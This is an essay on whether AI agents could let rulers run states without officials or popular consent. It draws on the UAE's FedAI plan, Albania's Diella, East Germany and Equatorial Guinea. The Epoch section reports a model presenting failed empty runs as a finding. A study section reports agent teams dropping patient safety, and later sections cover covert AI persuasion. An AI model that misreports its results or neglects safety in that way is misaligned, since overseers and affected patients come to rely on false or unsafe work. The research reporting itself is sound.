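The American tax agency lost staff before its AI tools were ready. The United Arab Emirates is instead keeping its officials and putting AI agents to work beside them. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software tools. The country's plan is probably the most ambitious that any government has announced. The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies with large oil revenues and no parliament that can overrule the government, so little would stop its rulers from trying to replace civil servants with AI if the technology could already do the work.

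### The Emirati plan

In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that AI agents would transform half of the government's sectors, services and processes within two years. On 25 November his Cabinet approved a strategy for this, along with FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents. Two days later the government named FedAI's first 17 partners, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan). They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the local company Arabic.AI (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*).

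The strategy sets several numerical targets, and each would take different evidence to check.

| Target | Evidence needed to check it |
|---|---|
| Agents transform 50% of sectors, services and processes by about April 2028 | A full list of them, and a rule for when one counts |
| Operations and new strategies take at least 50% less time | Timings of similar cases before and after |
| Quality and accuracy improve by 90% | Error counts before and after, by the same graders |
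| 80,000 federal employees train in AI | Attendance records, and ideally tests of what people learned |
| At least 90% of agent systems run on secure government infrastructure | An inventory of systems |

The November announcements contain targets and counts of partners but no measurements of this kind. The accuracy target is also hard to interpret, because an office that gets 90% of its letters right can't become 90% more accurate. Perhaps the Cabinet means that errors will fall by 90%, which for this office would be an impressive drop from ten wrong letters in a hundred to one.

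What counts as "transformed" is even less clear. Gokulan writes of transforming services through agentic AI, while Ata, in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, describes a move to "models supported by Agentic AI". The government could count a service where an agent supports the work by drafting a letter for an official, or one where the agent takes over the work by deciding the case and sending the letter.

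The result also depends on what the government counts. Suppose a ministry has 100 procedures, and ten of them make up 90% of its cases. It could meet the target by transforming the 50 rarest procedures and leave about 95% of its daily work unchanged.

Most of the agents are still to come. The Cabinet has made an assistant called Mira the only platform for the government's services, according to Sky News Arabia's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي*, but people can't use it until March 2027. Dubai's emirate-level government started a separate programme in October to assess hundreds of cases across 33 government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). Abu Dhabi is working with OpenAI and making its rules readable by AI. These are sensible first steps, but there is a lot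 left to do by April 2028.

The announcements are also vague about who will approve the agents' decisions. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that more than 100 federal officials attended an August workshop on using agents for strategy and policy, where the official line was "Human leads, AI enables". That could mean an official reads every refusal before it goes out and catches mistakes in particular cases, or only glances at a monthly chart of ten thousand refusals and misses them.

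The training target shows that the plan still relies on human employees. Nine companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Accenture, will help teach federal employees to use agents in their daily work. A sceptic could answer that employees who show an agent how to do their jobs make themselves easier to replace, and that the cuts may come later. This would fit the gradual adoption that Forethought expects. The plan is therefore evidence of what rich rulers with few domestic obstacles think AI can do by 2028, but very little evidence of what it could do eventually.

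FedAI could increase the rulers' control even if its agents only assist. If every ministry runs its agents on one platform, the platform's administrators could see and change how all of them work. If Mira becomes the only way to renew a licence, the rulers could easily and quietly punish someone by blocking their account. The government has not announced any such use, but these systems would already make it possible.

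The platform also depends on foreign suppliers. Four of the partners Faisal names are American companies. CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* describes agents running on government-controlled infrastructure, which would make it harder for a supplier to switch them off. But the government would still need chips and, probably, new models from abroad.

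### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced a cabinet that included a chatbot called Diella. He said that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, and that this would free them of corruption. Albania's National Agency for Information Society built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). It had previously been an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people find services and obtain official documents. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama himself responsible for Diella.

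A year later, AI in procurement was still a goal. In the autumn of 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the government aimed to introduce it by the autumn of 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. She spoke at the signing of an agreement for UNOPS, a United Nations agency that manages projects and purchasing, to give Albania's central purchasing body six months of technical help. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* left out the year, which made the introduction of AI sound much closer.

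Human officials were therefore presumably still deciding tenders. Diella's work was closer to a press officer's. In November 2026 it presented a new centralised purchasing system in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*.

Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere* credits the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, with revealing how this affects the plans for Diella. The allegations concern the agency and are not evidence that the chatbot did anything wrong.

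Even if an honest AI picked the winner of every tender, officials would still have many opportunities for corruption. Suppose a hospital needs ten ambulances and a bribed official writes the requirements. He asks for a wheelbase of exactly 3,665 mm because only one dealer sells such a van. The AI could score every bid perfectly and still give that dealer the contract.

The AI would probably be more useful if it read the requirements first and warned that only one firm could meet them. But someone has to act on the warning, and the agency that maintains the software could remove the warning. A ruler who replaced his purchasing officials with AI would have fewer people to watch, but those who maintained the AI would matter much more.

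### How well agents do office work

Tests outside government offer better evidence of what agents can do. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own work by giving six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they apply to human work, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

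Epoch published results for newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. None of the six models in this round met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. If the two rounds are comparable, the Fable models gained 17 points in about a month.

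A model that scores 82% can still make at least one mistake in most reports. If a report has ten requirements and the model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the share of reports that meet every requirement is probably higher, but someone still has to check every report to find the bad ones.

That person also has to understand the subject. In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these empty runs as an important finding about the models. A minister who relied on the summary would have learned something false.

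But much government work is easier than research. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that step. Renewing a driving licence, like making a chart, is a more clearly defined task than planning a research project.

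OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms and update customer records. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A ruler might also accept work that fails Epoch's standard, which many human civil servants would presumably fail too.

None of these tests covers a ministry's work. GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks released in November 2026, leaves out government because its makers wanted fields where the most advanced models are most valuable (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The management scholar Ethan Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. But he notes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that this standard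 excludes the physical world, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

Epoch's tasks came from people who wanted a good result, but tax inspectors often deal with people who want them to make mistakes. Officials also work with registers that have been wrong for decades and with other departments that refuse to pay their share. A ministry may have to defend a decision in court years later, whereas a test ends once the model submits its output.

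### Agents working in teams

An AI ministry would probably divide its work among many agents, as ministries now divide it among many people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five Claude models. In each team, one agent served as project manager, splitting the job into eight parts and giving each part to another agent.

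In the first task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. These goals conflicted because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. Any program that stayed within budget would therefore miss at least half of the cases.

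In the second task, the agents wrote a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles. They had to attract many readers while avoiding misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly false. In both tasks, the teams usually sacrificed more safety than a single agent did.

| Model | Drop in share of sepsis cases caught | Rise in share of false articles recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
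| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12–17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12–17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points | 12–17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point | 12–17 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had both the largest gap and the smallest, so an operator could not have predicted a team's behaviour from one task or from the model's general ability. For the sepsis program, a 59-point drop means missing about 16 more patients out of 28.

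The researchers traced much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes a problem is someone else's job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and less likely to fix harm they noticed. Across the five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the team. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. In the news task, this explanation held up consistently only for Opus 4.7.

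These agents mostly did the part the manager had given them and left the rest alone, as obedient staff often do. A ruler whose machines all follow orders could therefore still get a health service in which patients die because no agent is responsible for all of it.

Having the agents chat as a group and review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was a document setting out the safety requirements, together with one agent in charge of safety that could change any part of the program. That agent was also an AI, so the experiment doesn't show that a team needs a human supervisor. If anything, the result is encouraging for someone who wants to run a ministry with AI, because the remedy costs little and needs no new technology. But the researchers had already told the agents which danger mattered and how to measure it, and in a ministry someone has to decide that first. The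 experiment covered only Claude models, and other companies' models may behave differently.

### A building permit from application to completion

Suppose a family owns a two-storey shop and wants to add two floors of flats. The procedure varies by country, but it usually runs roughly as follows.

| Step | What an agent can do now | Visit to the site? | Does someone have to answer for the result? |
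|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the form and drawings are complete | All of it | No | No |
| Confirm who owns the land | All of it, if the register is right | If neighbours dispute the boundary | If owners disagree |
| Compare the drawings with rules on height, spacing and parking | Most of it | No | For exceptions |
| Examine the ground and the existing building | Read photographs and test results | Yes | Yes, the surveyor |
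| Check structure and fire safety | Most of the calculations | Often | Yes, an engineer |
| Consult neighbours and utilities | Send letters and summarise replies | No | When weighing objections |
| Grant or refuse the permit | Draft the decision | No | Yes |
| Collect the fee and issue the permit | All of it | No | No |
| Inspect the steel before builders pour concrete | Compare photographs with drawings | Yes | Yes, the inspector |
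| Certify that people can move in | Draft the certificate | Yes | Yes |
| Hear an appeal | Prepare the file | Sometimes | Yes |

An agent could do most of the desk work today if someone gave it access to the records and checked a sample of its results. The family might learn within minutes that a drawing was missing, instead of waiting three weeks for a letter. Rules in a form AI can read, like those Abu Dhabi is preparing, would help. The Emirati federal target probably wouldn't cover this permit, though, because local authorities in each emirate handle building permits.

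The site visits are harder to automate. The family's old drawings may show foundations 1.2 metres deep, but someone has to dig a hole and measure them to be sure. Checking whether builders used enough steel becomes slow and expensive once they have poured concrete over the bars. Builders could send photographs, but a dishonest one could photograph a different site, much as officials in Macheng county staged a seemingly miraculous rice field for visitors. Drones, sensors inside the concrete and eventually robots could do much of the inspection, so the need for human inspectors may be temporary.

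If the new building would be 40 centimetres too tall, someone has to decide whether the family's need for flats outweighs the neighbour's loss of sunlight. AI could decide this, and might do so more consistently than a town official who knows the family. But the losing side will want to know who is responsible and where to complain.

Responsibility matters even more for safety. If the new floors collapse, the engineer who approved them may lose her licence or go to prison. This gives her a reason to reject a bad design, and it gives the bank that lends for the flats some confidence in her signature. AI has no licence to lose, but the state could promise to compensate victims for its AI's mistakes, as an insurer would. After a few years with hardly any collapses, people might trust the AI's certificate more than an engineer's. So the state may not need a responsible official for every permit,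 provided a court can order it to pay and the government will obey the court.

In a state with one ruler and no officials, only the ruler could answer for the result. If his country issued 100,000 permits a year and he spent one minute on each, he would need about 1,700 hours, most of a normal working year, so he would leave the decisions to AI. The family could appeal to another AI, which might well correct an honest mistake but could not overrule the ruler if the mistake was his.

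A ruler can do a lot of damage by setting aside the state's own rules. In 2018, shortly before an election, Turkey's government let owners of buildings that broke planning rules legalize them for a fee, and millions applied. In February 2023, earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people in the country. It is unclear how many of them died in buildings covered by the amnesty, and many other buildings had permits but were badly built. AI inspectors might have caught some of the bad construction, but they could not have stopped the amnesty, because the government itself had chosen to grant it.

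## East Germany: ruling without legitimacy

For most of its existence, from 1949 to 1990, East Germany issued permits and collected taxes while many of its people thought it had no right to rule them. The Communist party came to power under Soviet occupation and never won a free election, and most East Germans could watch a richer, democratic Germany on television. The state still lasted forty years, so it is a good case for studying how much legitimacy matters to a ruler whose enforcers obey him.

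### The secret police

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, in a country of about 16.4 million people. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a study that put the number of informers at around 189,000, revising an earlier estimate of 174,000.

| | Number in 1989 | East Germans for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 91,000 | 180 |
| Informers | 189,000 | 87 |
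| Both together | 280,000 | 59 |

The Irish Times' *Secret society* puts the total lower, at 250,000, or one for every 68 people, and says that neither the Gestapo nor the KGB had such a dense network. The KGB had roughly one full-time employee for every 600 Soviet citizens.

The study reported in DW found that informers' main motive was political conviction. So the regime had legitimacy with a minority, and it needed that minority to watch everyone else. A regime that used cameras and software to watch people and read every message would need almost no legitimacy for surveillance.

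### What the police could not prevent

*Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993) reports that more than two and a half million people had left East Germany for the West by the early 1960s. About half were under 25, and many were doctors, engineers or skilled workers. Leaving was easy because anyone in East Berlin could take a local train to the western half of the city. On 13 August 1961 the government began to build the Berlin Wall, where at least 140 people died over the next 28 years.

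The wall worked as coercion. It stopped most of the emigration within weeks and kept the workforce in the country for a generation, but it couldn't make people work hard. In October 1989 the head of the planning commission, Gerhard Schürer, told the party leadership that labour productivity was 40% below West Germany's. Nobody knows how much of that gap came from low effort, since East German factories also had old machines and the usual problems of central planning. Workers had secure jobs and little to spend extra pay on, so even a convinced Communist might have left work early to queue for scarce goods such as bathroom tiles. The Stasi had officers in the large factories who could look for sabotage, but they could hardly arrest people for working without enthusiasm.

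The spying itself probably did harm. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders, where the density of informers differed because each district office recruited in its own way. They reported in 2021 that, after reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less and earned less. An automated system might do less of this damage, because people who fear cameras rather than informers can still trust their neighbours.

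### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a failing organisation or state. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. In his original theory each tends to weaken the other, so a government can reduce protest at home by letting its critics emigrate.

People who wanted to leave East Germany had to apply for an exit visa and keep applying despite harassment. This identified the discontented, and the authorities let some of them go. After the rules loosened in late 1983, about 65,000 more people left than otherwise would have. Crime soon fell in the counties that had lost the most people, but several years later more people from those counties were trying to cross the border illegally. Those who stayed had learned that making trouble was a good way to get a visa, and the government estimated in an internal report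 that every permitted departure produced one or two new applicants.

In 1989, exit (emigration) and voice (protest) grew together in East Germany. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) argues that this combination brought down the regime and departed from the usual pattern, including the one in his own earlier work. Bleiker describes the sequence of events.

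| 1989 | People leaving | People protesting |
|---|---|---|
| August | 661 cross from Hungary into Austria during a picnic at the border | Illegal opposition groups are forming |
| September | Hungary opens its border on the 11th, and 15,000 reach the West in three days | Weekly demonstrations grow in Leipzig |
| 2 October | Special trains take refugees from West German embassies | Police violently disperse 25,000 in Leipzig |
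| 9 October | Thousands leave every day | 70,000 march in Leipzig |
| 4 November | About 10,000 leave every day | Over 500,000 gather in East Berlin |

Some demonstrators chanted "We want out" and others chanted "We're staying here", partly as a threat. *We want out/We're staying put* (2021), a blog essay on Hirschman, says the same people often shouted both, though a Berlin newspaper reported in September that the two groups in Leipzig had separated. Either way, those who remained could see from the departures that the state was losing control. Pfaff's *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* develops this into a theory of how emigration can set off mass protest.

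The departures also did direct damage by leaving hospitals, public transport and factories short of workers. Bleiker reports that army units sent to fill the gaps could not replace the people who had left. One estimate he cites put the loss at ten billion marks for every 10,000 emigrants. That is a million marks each, or more than sixty years of average pay, so the estimate is probably too high.

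### Whether machines would have saved the regime

The people with the guns did not use them, so the regime's collapse does not prove that a ruler needs consent. On 9 October the authorities in Leipzig had about 8,000 police, soldiers and militia ready. The leaders in Berlin gave no clear order to attack, and the local commanders held back when they saw the size of the crowd. Some militiamen had already refused to turn out. The Soviet Union, whose troops had crushed an uprising in 1953, still had more than 300,000 soldiers in the country, but Mikhail Gorbachev kept them in their barracks.

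Obedient machines would have removed the risk of refusal, and enough of them could have dispersed 70,000 people without Soviet help. China's government had cleared the centre of Beijing that June with human soldiers, and it is still in power. On 9 November a party spokesman, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly announced that East Germans could travel abroad immediately. Crowds gathered at the crossings, and officers without instructions eventually opened the gates. Machine guards would presumably have kept the gates shut until ordered to open them, so the wall might have stayed closed.

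Machines could not have made the leaders willing to give that order. Honecker, the party leader, was ill, his colleagues were plotting to remove him, and the state depended on Western credit. Schürer warned that just stopping the growth of foreign debt would cut living standards by 25 to 30% and make the country ungovernable. He overestimated the debt, but the leaders believed him, and a massacre would have endangered their next loan. Machines in East Germany also could not have closed Hungary's border with Austria, although they could have stopped people travelling to Hungary.

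East Germany was also unusually hard to rule without consent. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1986 that regimes survive because people lack a preferable alternative, whether or not they think the regime is legitimate. East Germans had an alternative an hour away in West Germany, which shared their language and gave citizenship to any of them who arrived. A ruler whose people had nowhere better to go might never face such an exodus.

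East Germany is the strongest argument for the view that surveillance can replace consent altogether. If people can't leave or organise unseen, they will obey regardless of what they believe, and after a few years they may stop thinking about it. This is probably right about preventing protests, but it is less clear that surveillance can replace consent in running hospitals and factories.

### Which kinds of legitimacy a ruler could claim

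Each of Weber's three grounds of legitimacy gives people a different reason to obey. Under traditional authority, they obey a king because their grandparents obeyed his grandfather. Under charismatic authority, they obey a leader because they believe he has extraordinary gifts, as a prophet's followers do. Under legal authority, they obey an office and the rules that define it. For example, a tax inspector can demand to see a shop's accounts because the law gives her that power while she holds the job.

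A hereditary monarch who replaced his clerks with AI could still claim to rule by tradition, but a usurper would have no such claim, and his family might need generations to acquire one.

Charisma is easier to claim, especially for a man whose machines had just cured a common disease. But Weber thought that followers desert a charismatic leader when his successes stop. People might also credit the machines rather than him. In *Rule by automation*, Szalai (2026) reviews a book by the historian Jill Lepore, who compares faith in AI with the divine right of kings because both rest on a source that supposedly knows what people cannot. If subjects came to revere the AI for its wisdom, they might reasonably ask why one man could overrule it.

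Legal authority looks the most promising, since software can apply a rule to a million cases without favouritism. But the ruler must obey the rules too, so he could claim legal authority only as long as he rarely told his machines to break them openly.

Political scientists often add performance as a fourth ground, meaning that people accept a government because life under it is good. Honecker tried this after 1971 with a large housing programme, low rents and bread rolls at five pfennigs. This won him some acceptance, but he paid for it partly with foreign loans, and West German television kept raising the standard of living that East Germans expected. A ruler with very capable AI could improve people's lives far more than Honecker did, so performance is probably the ground he could claim most convincingly. But support based on performance falls in a bad year, when he needs it most.

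### Whether people accept decisions made by AI

People's willingness to accept AI in government depends heavily on what it would do. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, about 70% would give AI at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but most wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. Distrust of politicians can make people more willing to let AI govern. In a 2021 survey by Spain's IE University, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm.

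Efficiency may win only limited acceptance for AI in government. In 2025 Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr ran a preregistered survey experiment in which people read descriptions of AI used in tax, welfare and policing. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust but made people feel they had less control. When the descriptions also stressed that decisions were hard to understand, challenge or reverse, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. A ruler whose courts could not overrule him would have all three problems.

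People also seem to mind AI when it speaks for politicians. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how at least 1,800 people in the United States and Britain reacted to political campaigning. They report that people reacted more negatively when the outreach was meant to persuade and, separately, when it was done through AI.

These are mostly opinions about imagined situations. A real decision can provoke a much stronger reaction if it goes against people. In August 2020 an algorithm in England lowered nearly 40% of the school-leaving grades that teachers had proposed after the pandemic cancelled exams. Students protested, and the government dropped the results within four days. The government had to worry about voters, but a ruler with machine police could have kept the grades. Students would then have had to decide whether to keep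 studying for exams they thought were unfair.

### Whether AI could manufacture consent

A ruler who lacked legitimacy might use AI to talk people into granting it. AI is good at changing minds in a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the shifts in ratings with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

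| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI won largely by volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, which would help a ruler with a poor record to defend. In the fourth experiment, AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

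When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Covert persuasion did much worse. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

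Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. But a dictator could make everyone complete a 14-minute conversation with one each month before receiving their wages, which would take less than three hours a year. Nobody has tested whether the effects would add up or whether people would just learn what to type. East Germany's compulsory political lessons in schools and its youth organisation, which most teenagers joined, did not save the state, but they were much less engaging than a good chatbot.

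Doubt may also be easier to create than devotion. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's existing views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days but never more confident. Doubt might be enough for a ruler who only wants people to stay at home, but it would do less to get a nurse to work a double shift.

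A ruler would have to keep out other voices as well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), a study of 3,996 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that AI could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as readily as lower it, but that later corrections reversed the increase. Yet blocking outside voices can also leave people less satisfied with the regime. The political scientists Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in 2009 that East Germans who could receive West German television were more satisfied with their regime than those in the area around Dresden, who could not. They suggest that the broadcasts made life in a dull country more bearable.

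None of these experiments tested whether people could be persuaded to accept a ruler they could not remove. Most concerned policies in which participants had little personal stake, whereas East Germans could check what the party told them against what they found in the shops. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no evidence so far that AI's success at persuasion in studies has carried over into the real world. Persuasion would probably help a ruler who already governed fairly well much more than one whose hospitals were short of nurses.

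### If the ruler no longer needs his subjects' work

How much legitimacy is worth to a ruler therefore depends on what he still needs from people.

| What consent provides | With machine forces only | With machine forces and workers |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal police, soldiers and informers | No longer needed | No longer needed |
| Careful, willing work | Still needed | Hardly needed |
| Skilled people who choose to stay | Still needed, unless he builds a wall | No longer needed |
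| Cooperation in daily life, such as reporting an infection | Useful | Useful |

Suppose resentment makes people produce 20% less. If people do all the work, the ruler loses 20% of his country's output. If machines do 90% of it, he loses 2%, which he could easily ignore.

Emigration would also stop hurting him. From the 1960s, East Germany sold West Germany the freedom of more than 30,000 political prisoners for over three billion marks. A ruler who needed no workers could open the border and let his critics leave, which would keep the country quiet, as Hirschman's original theory predicts. Both pressures that brought down East Germany would then be weak, since departures would do him little harm and his forces would not hesitate when facing a crowd. Legitimacy would still make an epidemic somewhat easier to manage, and he might want people's affection for its own sake, but he could hold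 the country without either.

This is a large concession to the argument that a ruler could run a state with almost no people, but it holds only if AI can do the full work of governing. If AI replaced only soldiers and police, legitimacy would matter less, but the ruler would still need it. A ruler who automated his police before his hospitals could clear protesters from the streets of Leipzig, but he would still need a wall to stop his doctors from leaving.

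## Equatorial Guinea: a guarded oil economy and a neglected population

A ruler who didn't need his subjects' work might not need to govern most of them either. If he had a large income from one guarded place and could put down unrest everywhere else, he could leave the rest of the country without decent schools, clinics or courts. It would then matter much less to him whether AI could do the full work of government, because he wouldn't want most of it done.

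Equatorial Guinea has come close to this without AI. It is a small former Spanish colony in Central Africa. Its capital, Malabo, is on the island of Bioko, but most of its people live on the mainland. Teodoro Obiang seized power from his uncle in 1979 and still rules. Foreign companies found large oil fields off the coast in the 1990s, and the country became the third-largest oil producer in sub-Saharan Africa.

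### Who works the fields and who guards them

Around 2008, the anthropologist Hannah Appel visited a drilling rig where 115 men from 20 countries worked for 17 companies (*The Licit Life of Capitalism*, 2019). Foreigners held the senior posts, while Equatoguineans filled 11 of the 14 catering jobs and did much of the manual work. Each man had a counterpart who took over when he went home, so the rig needed about 230 people. Many of the foreigners saw little of the country beyond the airport.

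The three largest American companies also had walled compounds on land, with their own electricity and water. One had most of its food shipped from Houston. None of the three let Equatoguinean employees live inside.

The sea provides much of the oil rigs' protection. One manager told Appel that a rig has a huge moat around it, and another said that his company called the navy if a boat drifted too close. On land, Hess and ExxonMobil hired guards from a firm that the president's brother owned. Both companies said the firm had a monopoly, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004), though four other companies said they could hire guards elsewhere. For many years Moroccan soldiers protected Obiang himself. Like machines, foreign guards appeal to a ruler partly because they have no local following that could help them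 take power.

### Where the oil money went

The oil companies gave the government a share of the oil and paid tax on their profits, and the government told them where to send the money. Much of it went to an account at Riggs Bank in Washington. Withdrawals needed the signatures of the president and either his son, who was minister of mines, or his nephew, who ran the treasury. More than $35 million went from this account to two companies that the bank knew nothing about, and the Senate investigators had reason to believe that the president controlled at least one of them. ExxonMobil also rented its compound from the president's wife.

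Obiang's treasury was therefore about as private as Mobutu's, but it took far fewer people to fill. A handful of foreign companies and three signatories could supply most of the state's revenue, with hardly any tax collectors. The family still has much influence over oil sales. In 2026 the vice president, another of Obiang's sons, replaced a Chinese partner with a little-known Singapore-based trader, according to Africa Intelligence's *Teodorin Obiang chooses unknown trader to sell state-owned GEPetrol's crude* (2026).

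In 2011, near the height of the boom, the government spent 3% of its budget on education and less than 2% on health. Human Rights Watch's *Manna From Heaven* counts 45 countries with similar income per head that spent at least four times as much on the two together. Infrastructure took 82%. Obiang said this would lay the groundwork for a modern economy, and the country did get good roads, five airports and eight ports. But the government also began building a new capital in the jungle, and companies partly owned by the president's family won large construction contracts. Some of the imbalance may be because a minister can take a share of an inflated motorway contract more easily than a share of several thousand teachers' salaries.

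The government continued to spend little on education and health after the oil boom ended. In 2022 it spent 0.9% of GDP on education, compared with an average of 4.1% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank's *Country Economic Memorandum report on Equatorial Guinea 2025* (2025). It spent 0.7% on health. Families paid more than 77% of the country's health spending in 2021, the third-highest share in the world, according to P4H, a health-financing network.

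### Income and living conditions

| Period | Income per head | Living conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before oil | $330 | More than half the people had no safe water nearby (1995) |
| 2012, the peak | $24,304 | 42% of primary-age children were not in school |
| 2015–17 | Falling | Still more than half had no safe water nearby |
| 2022 | Less than the 2012 peak | 58% lived on less than $8.30 a day, and 31% lacked safe water |
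| 2024–25 | About $4,100, in 2015 prices | 61% were poor, and life expectancy was about 61 |

The first three rows come from Human Rights Watch, the fourth mainly from the World Bank's *Poverty & Equity Brief* (2025), and the last from the World Bank's country profile, *Equatorial Guinea*. The sources measure income and safe water differently, so the table shows the general pattern better than exact changes.

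The figure for peak income per head is probably too high, because it implies a population of about 780,000 in 2012, while the World Bank's poverty figures imply about 1.8 million ten years later. If the 2012 population was really 1.2 million, income per head was about $16,000. That was still roughly Chile's level, yet almost half of Equatorial Guinea's young children were not in school.

Some conditions did improve. The World Bank reports that deaths of children under five and child malnutrition have both halved since the 2000s, and that by 2022 only 3% of people lived in a household with a school-age child who was not enrolled. Deaths in childbirth fell by about two-thirds between 1995 and 2015. So the government neglected its people, doing far less for them than it could afford, but it did not abandon them completely.

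### What falling output has changed

Oil production has been falling since 2012. According to the IMF's *Third Review Under the Staff-Monitored Program* (2026), the economy is now smaller than it was in 2005 and shrank by an estimated 6.4% in 2025. *Recesión en Guinea Ecuatorial seguirá hasta 2027* (2026), from Radio Macuto, an outlet critical of the government, cites a World Bank figure of 5.8% and a forecast that the recession will last until 2027. Next year's budget is about $1.9 billion (Diarra, *Equatorial Guinea Budget Passes at US$1.9B*, 2026), or roughly $1,000 per person.

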